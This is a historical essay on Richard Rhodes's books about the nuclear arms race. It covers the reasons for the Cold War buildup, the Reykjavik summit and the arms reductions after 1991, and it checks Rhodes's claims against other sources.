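# Richard Rhodes's histories of the nuclear arms race and what they suggest for limits on AI competition

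## Why the superpowers built so many nuclear weapons

Richard Rhodes (born 1937) is an American historian and journalist best known for his four-volume history of nuclear weapons. *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which won the Pulitzer Prize, begins with the early twentieth-century physics that led to the discovery of fission and ends with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Dark Sun* (1995) covers the hydrogen bomb. *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) covers the Cold War buildup and the diplomacy that began to end it, and *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010) covers what came after. People who work on AI policy now read the books for precedents.

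The superpowers were in an arms race, in which each of two rivals adds weapons largely because the other has them or might get them. The theory behind it was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by being able to answer it with unacceptable damage. The economist Jacob Viner worked out a version within months of Hiroshima, starting, as The New York Review of Books recounts, from the fact that one bomb could destroy a city. If so, a country needs only a few weapons that will survive an attack, get through, and destroy something the attacker can't bear to lose, even if its enemy has more. That small arsenal is a minimum deterrent, and beyond it more weapons add little. In *Richard Rhodes*, a podcast interview with Joseph Walker, Rhodes credited the British physicist Patrick Blackett with the view that a country needs only the ability to destroy an enemy's top five cities.

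Rhodes wrote *Arsenals of Folly* to explain why the two sides built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, according to the transcript of a Carnegie Council talk of the same title (Rhodes, Rosenthal and Myers, 2007).

The standard count of warheads, from the Federation of American Scientists, peaked at about 70,300 worldwide in 1986, according to Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, which also quotes the Pentagon's figure for the American peak, 31,255 in 1967. TIME puts the Soviet peak at 40,159, in 1986. HumanProgress' *Nuclear arsenals dwindle* gives a lower world total for 1986, 64,449. The world totals probably differ because of retired warheads, which the Federation includes in the global total but not in each country's stockpile, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026).

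Rhodes is less careful with these numbers when he speaks. He told the Carnegie audience that in 1985 the two sides had 50,000 to 70,000 *strategic* weapons ready to launch on warning. That range fits all their warheads, including short-range weapons and weapons in storage, and far fewer were on alert. He told Walker that the Soviets built twice as many weapons as the Americans, but the Soviet peak was about 1.3 times the American one. The book's figure is too low, at about fifty thousand for the whole world in the mid-1980s, according to *'Apocalyptic accumulation' of nuclear firepower*, a newspaper review by Patsilelis. These errors don't affect the question of why the superpowers built so many weapons, which would be just as worth asking if the arsenals had been half as large.

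The timing matters more than the peaks. These are the stockpiles that Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists:

| Country | 1955 | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,422 | 31,139 | 27,519 | 23,368 |
| Soviet Union | 200 | 6,144 | 19,235 | 38,582 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 271 | 500 | 350 |
| France | 0 | 32 | 188 | 360 |
| China | 0 | 5 | 180 | 222 |

### What leaders thought was enough

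McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969 that a decision that brought one bomb down on one city of one's own country would be a catastrophic blunder. Ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history, he wrote, and a hundred on a hundred was unthinkable. The wording here follows Rhodes's version of the article, which he called almost verbatim.

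Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told Rhodes much the same about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and forced the Soviet Union to remove them. Rhodes asked why the United States wasn't more aggressive, given that it had several hundred long-range missiles and the Soviets had four. McNamara answered that neither he nor Kennedy would have accepted any decision that might lead to even one bomb falling on an American city.

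(The four is doubtful. It probably belongs to 1961, and historians usually credit the Soviets with a few dozen by the time of the crisis.)

McNamara's figures illustrate the same point on a larger scale. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview from 1986, he recalled about 6,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones, most of them on bombers. Yet in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara* he called this superiority "not usable", because Soviet forces that survived an American first strike could still have done unacceptable damage. He had also underestimated the danger. In the same interview, he said he learned nearly thirty years after the missile crisis that there had been roughly 162 Soviet warheads in Cuba, some 90 of them meant for use against an invasion, when the CIA had believed there were none. Historians still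 argue about whether American superiority helped frighten Khrushchev into backing down.

China is the real example of a minimum deterrent. In 2007 Rhodes put its force at 20 intercontinental missiles. A Chinese graduate student at Harvard had told him that half of them wouldn't make it, but ten were plenty. "Two are plenty," Rhodes added. The figure of 20 covers only long-range missiles; China had about 235 warheads in all in 2005 and 350 by 2020. Still, China's stockpile was about a hundredth the size of the American one in 1985, when it was living alongside two superpowers.

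This evidence is good but not conclusive. McNamara was speaking decades later, as a critic of nuclear strategy, and in office he approved a thousand new missiles. The number of bombs considered enough also varies, from one when McNamara remembers Cuba, to ten when the student talks about China, to 300 when McNamara's staff does the planning. A cautious president can be deterred by one bomb but unwilling to bet that his opponent would be too.

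### Where the numbers came from

Rhodes thinks the most basic reason for the buildup was that officials mistakenly treated nuclear weapons like conventional ones, of which it is generally better to have more. His main example is Paul Nitze, who helped shape American nuclear policy from the 1940s to the 1980s. Nitze worked on the Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of what bombing had achieved in the Second World War. According to The New York Review of Books, he had already predicted that attacks on Japan's transport system would bring surrender by November 1945. After the war he visited Hiroshima, Nagasaki and burned-out Tokyo, and concluded that the atomic bomb had done nothing that firebombing couldn't do.

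Nitze's comparison was defensible as a measure of damage. The great raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people in one night. (Rhodes says at least 140,000, which is closer to the usual figure for Hiroshima.) According to Rhodes, Nitze missed that a single plane with a single small bomb had wrecked Hiroshima, and that a thousand planes could carry a thousand bombs. Nitze came away with a lifelong preference for large arsenals. He liked to say that dominance at the highest level of violence gives an advantage at every lower level, and Rhodes allows that this may well be true.

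Rhodes traces the warhead orders themselves to military budgets. In the first years after the war, only the Air Force had authority to hold nuclear weapons, and it saw early on, as he explained to Walker, the value of controlling the target list. The targets determined the number of warheads, which determined the number of bombers, which determined the Air Force's share of the defense budget.

This example uses invented numbers. Planners list 1,000 targets and want two warheads to reach each one, which is also the ratio a Nixon-era official uses for a missile attack in TIME's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. That would take 2,000 warheads, but they expect to lose half their bombers to breakdowns and air defenses, so they need 4,000. At four bombs to a plane, that means 1,000 bombers, plus tankers, bases and crews. Then a reconnaissance flight finds 100 more airfields, and the "requirement"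 rises by 400 warheads and 100 bombers without anyone having to argue for a bigger Air Force.

Rhodes says that the Air Force had 47 percent of the defense budget by the early 1950s (the exact figure may be off), and that the other services responded by saying they needed nuclear warheads too, the Navy for submarines and the Army for cannon.

Once enemy weapons are on the target list, the buildup has no natural end, because every new Soviet missile is a new target. Another of WGBH's interviewees recalled that targeting enemy forces meant a contest "without limit", and that McNamara therefore switched to the standard of assured destruction, which required a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker.

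Planners also credited each bomb with too little damage. Rhodes argues that nuclear weapons destroy cities mainly by fire, but the official estimates counted only blast. If fire burns out everything to twice the radius of the blast damage, it covers four times the area, and a planner who ignores it will ask for about four bombs to do the work of one on a large city. Rhodes suggested to Walker that the military used the blast-only formula because it justified more weapons. That may be true, but the wartime firestorms had depended heavily on the weather, and a planner who wants certainty has an honest reason to leave out an effect he thinks he can't predict.

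Leaving out fire also lowered the estimates of deaths. SIOP-62, the American war plan that took effect in 1961, was officially estimated to kill 285 million people. Rhodes thinks that fire would have raised the toll to between one and two billion. (In the Carnegie talk he dated the plan to the mid-1950s under General Curtis LeMay, but LeMay left Strategic Air Command before it was drawn up.) McNamara reviewed the plan at the command's headquarters in Omaha in 1961, and told WGBH of his "shock and amazement" that the options were basically all-out attacks.

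Rhodes told Walker that the Soviet Union built so many warheads mostly because of its planned economy. Every factory was supposed to produce 120 percent of its annual goal, and the warhead factories followed the same rule. It's hard to see how this could be most of the reason. Exceeding the goal by a fifth would explain only a fifth more warheads, but the Soviet stockpile grew sixfold between 1965 and 1985, so the goals themselves must have risen.

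Humiliation over Cuba fits the dates much better. Rhodes recounts that when Moscow agreed to withdraw its missiles, the Soviet negotiator told the American negotiator, John McCloy, that the Soviets would honor the agreement but that the Americans would never do this to them again. A 25-year buildup followed. Rhodes puts Soviet military spending during it at around 40 percent of national product, more than double most Western estimates, but nobody disputes that spending rose. If he is right that no Soviet leader before Mikhail Gorbachev had ever questioned the defense budget, little restrained the buildup.

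Rhodes also calls prestige a very big part of the arms race on all sides. Prestige may well explain why Britain and France have nuclear weapons at all, but both stopped at a few hundred. It can explain the superpowers' tens of thousands only if the prestige comes from being ahead.

### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means overstating a rival's strength or intentions, often to win support for more weapons. Rhodes finds it throughout the period, and the "missile gap" is the clearest example. In his 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, which was false. As president, he then had to decide how many Minuteman missiles to build.

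McNamara's staff calculated that about 300 warheads would destroy as much of the Soviet Union as anyone could need to destroy. Allowing for a 50 percent failure rate, they proposed 600. The Air Force proposed 10,000, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced to 3,000. Kennedy, on Rhodes's account, said that he had campaigned on a missile gap and couldn't do just 600. They compromised on 1,000. Another 54 older Titan missiles brought the US total to 1,054, a precise-looking number that came largely from a political compromise. Rhodes includes Atlas missiles among the older ones, but the Air Force had retired those by 1965.

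Rhodes says that Kennedy knew perfectly well there was no missile gap. McNamara gave a more charitable account. The CIA and the Air Force had made separate intelligence estimates, and somebody leaked the Air Force's much more alarming one to Congress. McNamara and his deputy took three or four weeks in office to establish that the gap was in America's favor, and McNamara insisted that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. If so, a threat can be exaggerated without anyone lying, when the evidence is thin and the people interpreting it have something to gain from a large threat.

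In *Arsenals of Folly*, Rhodes traces the influence of Richard Perle, Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, who worked in and around the Ford and Reagan administrations. He accuses their camp of deliberately using false intelligence to manipulate government and public opinion in the 1970s. John Newhouse, a historian of arms control, agrees in his review of the book, *A Somber Trip Down Memory Lane*, published in Arms Control Today. He says the CIA's leadership learned to let election results guide its choice between rival estimates of Soviet forces. The best-known episode is Team B, a panel of outsiders led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, which re-examined the agency's evidence in 1976 and reached more alarming conclusions. Pipes and Perle also belonged to a pressure group called the Committee on the Present Danger. The New York Review of Books noted that several of its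 members later held office under Reagan.

Nitze made the other side's argument best. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of him, he held that Soviet missiles could by then destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos, that Moscow could limit the damage from the remaining submarines and bombers, and that the Soviets, with their meticulous civil defense, did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable.

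The Soviet buildup was real. Between 1965 and 1985 the American stockpile shrank by a quarter while the Soviet one multiplied. But Nitze and his allies exaggerated what the Soviets could do with their weapons. The scenario required a Soviet leader to decide that the losses the American submarines still at sea could inflict would be bearable. In 1962, when the United States had a far bigger advantage, McNamara had considered what 300 Soviet warheads might do and decided that the losses would be unbearable.

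### Was it folly?

Rhodes told the Carnegie audience that he used the word because he couldn't think of a better one, but he immediately added that most of these people meant well and were dealing with an impossible problem.

A large part of the problem was Europe. In the early 1950s, McNamara told WGBH, the NATO allies believed that the Soviet bloc could field 175 divisions and that they needed 92 of their own. They adopted that goal at Lisbon in 1952. By 1954 it was clear that they wouldn't pay for it, and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed nuclear weapons instead. The goal fell to 30 divisions. The American stockpile then went from about 2,400 warheads to about 31,000 in ten years. Seen from here, Rhodes's category mistake looks more like a purchasing decision: warheads were cheaper than 62 divisions. (McNamara also thought that the West had consistently overestimated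 Soviet conventional strength, so there is some threat inflation in this too.)

There is also a serious reply to "two are plenty". In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 essay from the Air Force's research contractor RAND, Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence had stopped being simple once the Soviets had hydrogen bombs too. It now depended on the weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Two bombs that reach their targets may be plenty, but a country may have to own a great many to be sure that two will. This is right, but it is a better argument for weapons that are hard to find, such as missiles on submarines, than for large numbers of weapons.

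Multiple warheads on a single missile (MIRVs) show how sensible steps could add up to something foolish. The Nixon-era official writing in TIME explains that Washington built them because no other funded program could counter a rapid Soviet missile buildup, and because Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Both claims were accurate. But the same essay concedes that MIRVs gave an advantage to whichever side struck first, which made both countries less safe. If that was foolish, the folly lay in what the two countries did together, and neither could have fixed it alone.

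Rhodes thinks nuclear weapons probably kept the peace. He told Walker that deaths in war peaked in 1943, fell to one or two million a year after 1945 and have never gone back up, and that he sees no better explanation than nuclear deterrence. McNamara was more skeptical. In WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, he credited the balance of conventional forces, arguing that an attacker wants a superiority of about three to one and the Soviets may not have had it.

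The concession weakens Rhodes's argument less than it seems to. The long peace between the great powers was already under way in 1955, when the two sides together had about 4 percent as many warheads as the world had in 1986. Deterrence may therefore explain the peace, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers went on to build so many more weapons.

Rhodes's account of a false alarm suggests that the excess weapons were dangerous as well as wasteful, although *The Nuclear Seduction*, a study of Cold War crises, locates the danger in reckless behavior by the nuclear states during Third World conflicts. Rhodes writes that a duty officer called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, one night to report 200 incoming Soviet warheads. The officer called again to correct the number to 2,000, and a third time to explain that someone had put a practice tape in the computer.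 (Rhodes says this happened around 1977, but the tape incident was in November 1979.) Short warning times were the main danger in that incident, but the size of the Soviet arsenal also mattered, because nobody would have believed a report of 2,000 warheads if the Soviets had owned twenty.

Two of the supports that Rhodes gives his thesis are weak. The first is a study by the political scientist Jacek Kugler, who looked at Cold War confrontations such as the Berlin Airlift, Hungary and Vietnam and found that nuclear states lost about as often as they won. But Kugler could count only the disputes that happened. A nuclear state might have 100 potential disputes with weaker rivals, and in 60 of them the rival might give way before anything starts. If the other 40, where the rival likes its chances, split evenly, the record will show 20 wins and 20 losses, even though the state got its way 80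 times out of 100. Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this, but Kugler's result can't rule it out. The result also concerns having any nuclear weapons at all, so it is little help in judging whether 30,000 are more useful than 300.

The other weak support is a figure from the economist Seymour Melman, which Rhodes uses to show how much prosperity the arms race cost. By some rough estimates, Melman wrote, each dollar of civilian investment yields 20 to 25 cents of additional production every year in perpetuity. At a 20 percent return, with the proceeds reinvested, capital doubles in under four years, and no national economy has grown that fast for long. At a more ordinary 5 percent, the loss is a quarter or a fifth of what Melman's figure implies, which is still a great deal of money for warheads that McNamara's own staff thought unnecessary.

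## The 1986 Reykjavik summit

In October 1986, when the world's nuclear stockpiles were at their peak, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for two days in Reykjavik and nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program to build a shield against ballistic missiles. Rhodes gives the summit about sixty pages of *Arsenals of Folly*, drawn from both sides' notes, and he also wrote a play about it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018).

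### How the two leaders came to want deep cuts

Gorbachev had run Soviet agriculture before he became leader in 1985, and Rhodes describes him as puzzled that so rich a country couldn't feed itself. He decided that he couldn't fix anything at home until he cut the defense budget, so he had to ask whether the United States was going to attack. He had traveled in Western Europe and Canada, and he concluded that countries with so much to lose wouldn't start a war.

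Rhodes credits Gorbachev with bringing to Reykjavik the idea of common security, which holds that a state is secure only when its rivals are secure too. Gorbachev said much the same in private. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports from Soviet documents that three weeks before the summit he told the Politburo, the ruling committee, that the Soviet position had to accept American security interests or the talks would fail. He also had less lofty motives. Blanton and Savranskaya, in *Reykjavik*, quote him warning his aides that without compromises "we will be pulled into an arms race beyond our power" and lose it. And he wanted to be rid of the Pershing II missiles that the United States had put in West Germany, which he called a gun pressed to the Soviet temple. Common security and near-bankruptcy were both reasons to compromise, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

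According to Rhodes, Reagan had long believed that only nuclear war could destroy the United States. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was supposed to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by shooting down missiles with lasers and particle beams in space. According to Arms Control Today, the speech surprised most of his closest advisers and appalled the governments in London, Paris and Bonn.

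Rhodes thinks that a war scare also influenced Reagan. In November 1983 NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Rhodes told the Carnegie audience that it very nearly led Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, to believe that a real attack was starting and that he should strike first. He is more careful in the book, where he writes that the Soviets "may or may not have believed a NATO attack was imminent." Historians still dispute how close it came. Skeptics point out that the known Soviet military response was limited, and that nobody has found a record of the Politburo treating the exercise as an imminent attack. Able Archer may have made Reagan keener to talk, but it can't have given him his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, because he had announced SDI eight months earlier.

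### The two days

American officials expected little. The best result in Shultz's briefing book was a limit on missile warheads somewhere between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. (George Shultz was Reagan's secretary of state.)

Gorbachev offered far more on the first morning, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He would halve strategic arms (long-range missiles and bombers), with substantial cuts in the heavy missiles that most worried American officials. He would also eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe, stop insisting that British and French weapons count toward the total, and accept on-site inspection. In return, both countries would promise not to withdraw for at least ten years from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses, and they would test space weapons only in laboratories.

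Reagan liked the proposed cuts but objected to the conditions. He proposed a new treaty under which each side could test defenses with the other's observers present, and the United States would share any system that worked. Gorbachev didn't believe him. He said that afternoon that Washington wouldn't even let the Soviets have milk factories, and that sharing SDI would be "a second American Revolution." The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Reagan's reply that he would give up the project himself if he thought others wouldn't get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

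They made quick progress on everything else. Gorbachev handed over a sheet of data on both arsenals and suggested cutting every category in half instead of arguing about sublimits for years. A working group worked most of the night and agreed on the outline of a 50 percent cut. The next morning the two leaders agreed to have no medium-range missiles in Europe, 100 Soviet warheads in Asia, and 100 American warheads on American territory (US State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1986). Gorbachev then said that all his offers depended on the ABM pledge. They added a session that afternoon, and each side put forward a draft.

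| | Soviet draft | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Half of strategic arms gone | Half of strategic arms gone |
| By the end of 1996 | No strategic arms, including bombers | No offensive ballistic missiles |
| Work on SDI for ten years | No testing of space components outside laboratories | Any research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defenses, unless both agree otherwise |

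The American draft favored the United States more than it appeared to. In *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, Shultz recalls telling Reagan many times that the Soviets had an advantage only in ballistic missiles. A ban on those missiles alone would have left the United States with its bombers and cruise missiles.

Gorbachev asked what had happened to the bombers. Reagan said he had gotten a message that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. Then, according to the notes in the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. "We can do that," Gorbachev said. "Let's do it," said Shultz. The Soviet version, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, is even plainer, with Reagan speaking of "all nuclear explosive devices" and listing bombs, battlefield weapons,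 cruise missiles, submarine weapons and intermediate-range systems.

So in that exchange "all" meant every nuclear weapon. It is much less clear that either man would have signed such an agreement, and neither draft went that far. Reagan had spent the afternoon switching between "missiles" and "nuclear weapons," including in the story Rhodes likes best, in which he and Gorbachev return to Iceland in ten years to destroy the last missiles and throw a party for the whole world. Over lunch that day, according to Rowny, one of his arms control advisers, Reagan had asked whether he had made it clear to the Soviets that he would give up ballistic missiles but not all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's reply is also cooler in the Soviet transcript than in the American notes. In the transcript, he says that they could say that, and list the weapons.

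They never had to decide, because Gorbachev turned back to SDI and said he couldn't do without the word "laboratory." Reagan said research starts in a laboratory, but then you have to go outdoors to try it. He had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and his critics on the right were already "kicking his brains out." Gorbachev said people would call him a fool if he let the United States test weapons in space while he dismantled his missiles. Reagan asked him to agree as a personal favor. Gorbachev said that buying American grain would be a favor, but this was a matter of principle. They gave up shortly before seven. In the American notes, they part with a polite exchange about Nancy Reagan. The Soviet transcript ends more sourly, with Reagan telling Gorbachev he didn't think Gorbachev had wanted an agreement anyway.

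### Why a weak shield matters more as arsenals shrink

The deal failed over where engineers could test SDI, a system that didn't exist. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that it probably wouldn't work, and that decoys and extra launchers would defeat it cheaply. But decoys and launchers are only useful to a country that still has missiles, and he was offering to give his up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shield stops 90 percent of the warheads that reach it. If an enemy fires 1,000, then 100 get through, and the shield has protected nothing that matters. If the enemy fires ten, one gets through on average. If each warhead independently has a 10 percent chance of getting through, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten does, and a reckless leader might accept those odds.

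A first strike makes the problem worse. Suppose both sides have cut their arsenals to 100 warheads each, and the side with the shield attacks first and destroys 90 of the other's on the ground. If the other side fires its remaining ten, again about one gets through. Shultz describes the resulting fear that the first country to deploy a good defense could attack without expecting much retaliation, and that its rival might be tempted to use its weapons before they became obsolete.

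Reagan answered that nobody would deploy defenses until the ballistic missiles were gone, so there would be none left for a first strike. This is a good answer for the end of the ten years, but a weaker one for the years before then. If the deal collapsed in year seven, the Soviets would have a much smaller arsenal and the Americans would have spent seven years testing defenses.

The same arithmetic also supports Reagan's case, though. He kept comparing SDI to the gas masks people kept after governments outlawed poison gas. In a world without nuclear weapons, the danger would be a few hidden or newly built missiles, and a shield that is nearly useless against 1,000 warheads is decent protection against ten. But it protects only the country that owns it, so the whole argument depended on Reagan's promise to share it. Blanton and Savranskaya say that no member of his cabinet believed the United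 States could or would do so.

There was also a practical reason to allow research in the laboratory but ban testing outside it. A test in space is much harder to hide than laboratory work. Gorbachev remarked that laboratory research was impossible to monitor anyway, according to FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), an American government translation of the Soviet notes.

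### Who sank the deal

Rhodes blames the summit's failure on Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defense. In his account, Reagan asked each of his advisers about confining SDI testing to the laboratory, and all but Perle told him to take the deal. Perle said the limit would destroy SDI. Rhodes adds that Perle didn't believe in SDI and valued it as a way to prevent arms control.

The point about motive has some support. According to a 2014 Arms Control Wonk review of a memoir by Kenneth Adelman, who headed Reagan's arms control agency, Perle and his boss, Caspar Weinberger, wanted bargaining leverage in order to block deals. But saying Perle "didn't believe in SDI" is too simple. He told WGBH that a perfect shield was unlikely, then defended a partial one. In his own account of Reykjavik, he blames Gorbachev, who never explained to his satisfaction how defenses could threaten anyone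 once the offensive missiles were gone.

The story of the lone adviser doesn't hold up as well. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny agrees that most of the advisers thought Reagan could live with Gorbachev's proposal, but says that "several of us" told him he was right to refuse. Perle probably strengthened a decision that Reagan had already made. Reagan had rejected the Soviet conditions on the first morning, and on the second he said repeatedly that he could not retreat from his pledge. He also believed that Congress wouldn't pay for a program confined to laboratories, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," he wrote in his diary, as quoted by the writer Christopher Klein. Rhodes thinks Reagan was almost ready to accept the limit, but if so, he gave Gorbachev no sign of it.

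Gorbachev could have said yes too. The Politburo constrained him, since its members agreed that space weapons were dangerous and that the ABM Treaty had to stay, but they had left him some room. A week before the summit, he had told his planners not to link the cuts in strategic arms to space. On October 30, less than three weeks after Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would now allow SDI tests in the air and at ranges on the ground, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That slightly overstates his shift, since he feared tests in space most, but the shift suggests that insisting on the word "laboratory" was not worth losing the agreement at Reykjavik. Yonas (2016), SDI's first chief scientist, blames both men, Gorbachev for his fear of a space race and Reagan for a misguided commitment to the program.

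Reagan's admirers, by contrast, credit SDI with frightening the Soviets into making the concessions in the first place. First Things' *Reagan Unbound* recounts a version of this view from Adelman, who thought SDI was "little more than pie in the colorful sky of Ronald Reagan's imagination" but worked as a bluff because Reagan was so determined to have it and Gorbachev was equally determined to prevent it. Gorbachev did tie nearly everything he offered to limits on SDI, so it must have drawn out something. But he also had other reasons to want cuts, such as the Pershing missiles and the budget. And Reagan was never willing to trade SDI away, as he would have had to at some point for the bluff to be useful.

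### Failure or beginning

Rhodes says that Gorbachev changed his mind on his way to the press conference and decided the summit was a beginning rather than a failure. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev remembered it the same way. This was a change of plan, because the Politburo had decided beforehand that if the talks failed, Gorbachev would say so and blame Reagan.

The Americans withdrew their biggest proposals within a month of the summit, which counts against Rhodes's explanation that a proposal, once made, cannot be taken back. The follow-up directive that Reagan signed on November 3 left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Two days later, Shultz declined to discuss the new Soviet position on testing and withdrew his own offer to ban ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that doing without the missiles would require large increases in conventional forces. Margaret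 Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote that hearing how far Reagan had gone was "as if there had been an earthquake beneath my feet." Even if Gorbachev had given way on confining missile-defense testing to the laboratory, it is doubtful that the abolition deal would have lasted after Reagan returned home.

The personal side of the story is also less tidy than it sounds. Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before. But two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook." (He may have been playing to his audience.)

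The smaller bargains from Reykjavik lasted. Wilson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, credits the two leaders with advancing the talks on medium-range and strategic weapons there. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle medium-range missiles separately, without any limit on SDI. That summer he also gave up the 100 warheads in Asia, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. These missiles were a small part of the arsenals, and the treaty let each side keep the warheads, but it was the first agreement to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

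The INF Treaty's inspections were also new. The two governments exchanged data on where their missiles were, inspectors visited at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed, and each side stationed people outside one of the other's missile plants. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had predicted that once real disarmament began, the Soviets would want verification more than the Americans did.

Rhodes is therefore right that the summit was a beginning, but it led to a series of separate agreements on the issues that didn't depend on SDI. The proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, which makes the story so dramatic, produced no agreement.

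The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so there were no inspectors to settle the dispute.

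## Reductions after the Cold War and the case for abolition

In *The Twilight of the Bombs*, the last of his four books, Rhodes covers the years from 1990 to 2010 and writes that the world is "well along the way to eliminating nuclear weapons once and for all." Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, admired the storytelling but doubted the forecast. Rhodes's evidence is a series of episodes in which governments gave up nuclear weapons or tried to make others do so, and some of these episodes support his forecast much better than others.

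### The cuts of 1991

The superpowers cut their arsenals in two ways that year. The slow way was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which took nine years to negotiate. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and inspectors checked the results. (The real totals were higher, because a bomber that carried only bombs counted as one warhead.) The treaty took effect in December 1994, and the two sides finished the cuts in 2001. The Pentagon called them the "largest arms control reductions in history," according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

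On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons from surface ships and ground forces worldwide. Eight days later, on October 5, Gorbachev announced similar cuts, with no treaty and no inspectors. The idea came from Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser. As Perkovich retells Rhodes's account, the weapons in Germany had lost their purpose when the country reunified, and the ones on ships were causing protests in Japan and New Zealand. South Korea also wanted the weapons removed, but Washington was afraid of looking weak to North Korea. A worldwide withdrawal solved all of these problems at once.

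Rhodes told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, that Bush "split the nuclear arsenal in half right away." That is about right, since the American stockpile fell from roughly 21,400 warheads in 1990 to 11,000 in 1994.

The unilateral cuts worked because each government had its own reasons to get rid of the weapons it gave up, so neither had much need to count the other's. But nothing bound either government afterward. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that Russia still has about 1,794 tactical warheads and the United States 200. In February 2026 an American under secretary of state called this gap an "intolerable disadvantage" and a reason to want a different kind of treaty.

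### Securing Soviet weapons

Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Rhodes told his Carnegie audience that this was so dangerous because the Soviet system for guarding bomb material had worked well enough while the whole country had a fence around it, "a sort of prison camp," but had never needed the careful accounting of a country with open borders.

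Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for better security and for dismantling the weapons. In Operation Sapphire, the United States removed 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, according to Woolf's review of Rhodes's *The Twilight of the Bombs*. Rhodes estimates that 25 kilograms is enough for a crude bomb, so this was enough for 23 bombs.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also sent their warheads to Russia. *Bombendämmerung*, a 2011 review in Physics World, calls the payments they received "fulsome bribes" for weapons they couldn't operate anyway. That is a fair limit on the example, since it is much easier to sell a weapon you can't fire. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain also pledged to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia broke the pledge in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons, but any government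 considering a similar trade will remember the broken pledge.

### Proving that the weapons are gone

South Africa built six simple uranium bombs and took them apart around 1990. *The Fool's Protection of Nuclear Arms* (Kilian, 2011) reports that Rhodes attributes this largely to the apartheid government not wanting a future black government to inherit the bombs. (Kilian also says that South Africa tested three bombs, which is doubtful. Satellites detected one flash over the ocean in the late 1970s, and according to Woolf, later analysts thought it might have been an Israeli test.) South Africa then opened its production records, which was as important as the dismantling. Inspectors compared the uranium it had enriched with the uranium it still had, and the figures were close enough that people believed South Africa's account.

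Iraq had a harder time being believed. United Nations inspectors shut down its nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War, though they went in with very little support. Robert Gallucci, one of their leaders, told Rhodes that he rented cars from Avis and used a book cipher that took about three days to decode "Hi, Mom." When the inspectors found thousands of documents on the weapons program, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days. Iraq's method of enriching uranium was so old that the inspectors identified it with the help of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

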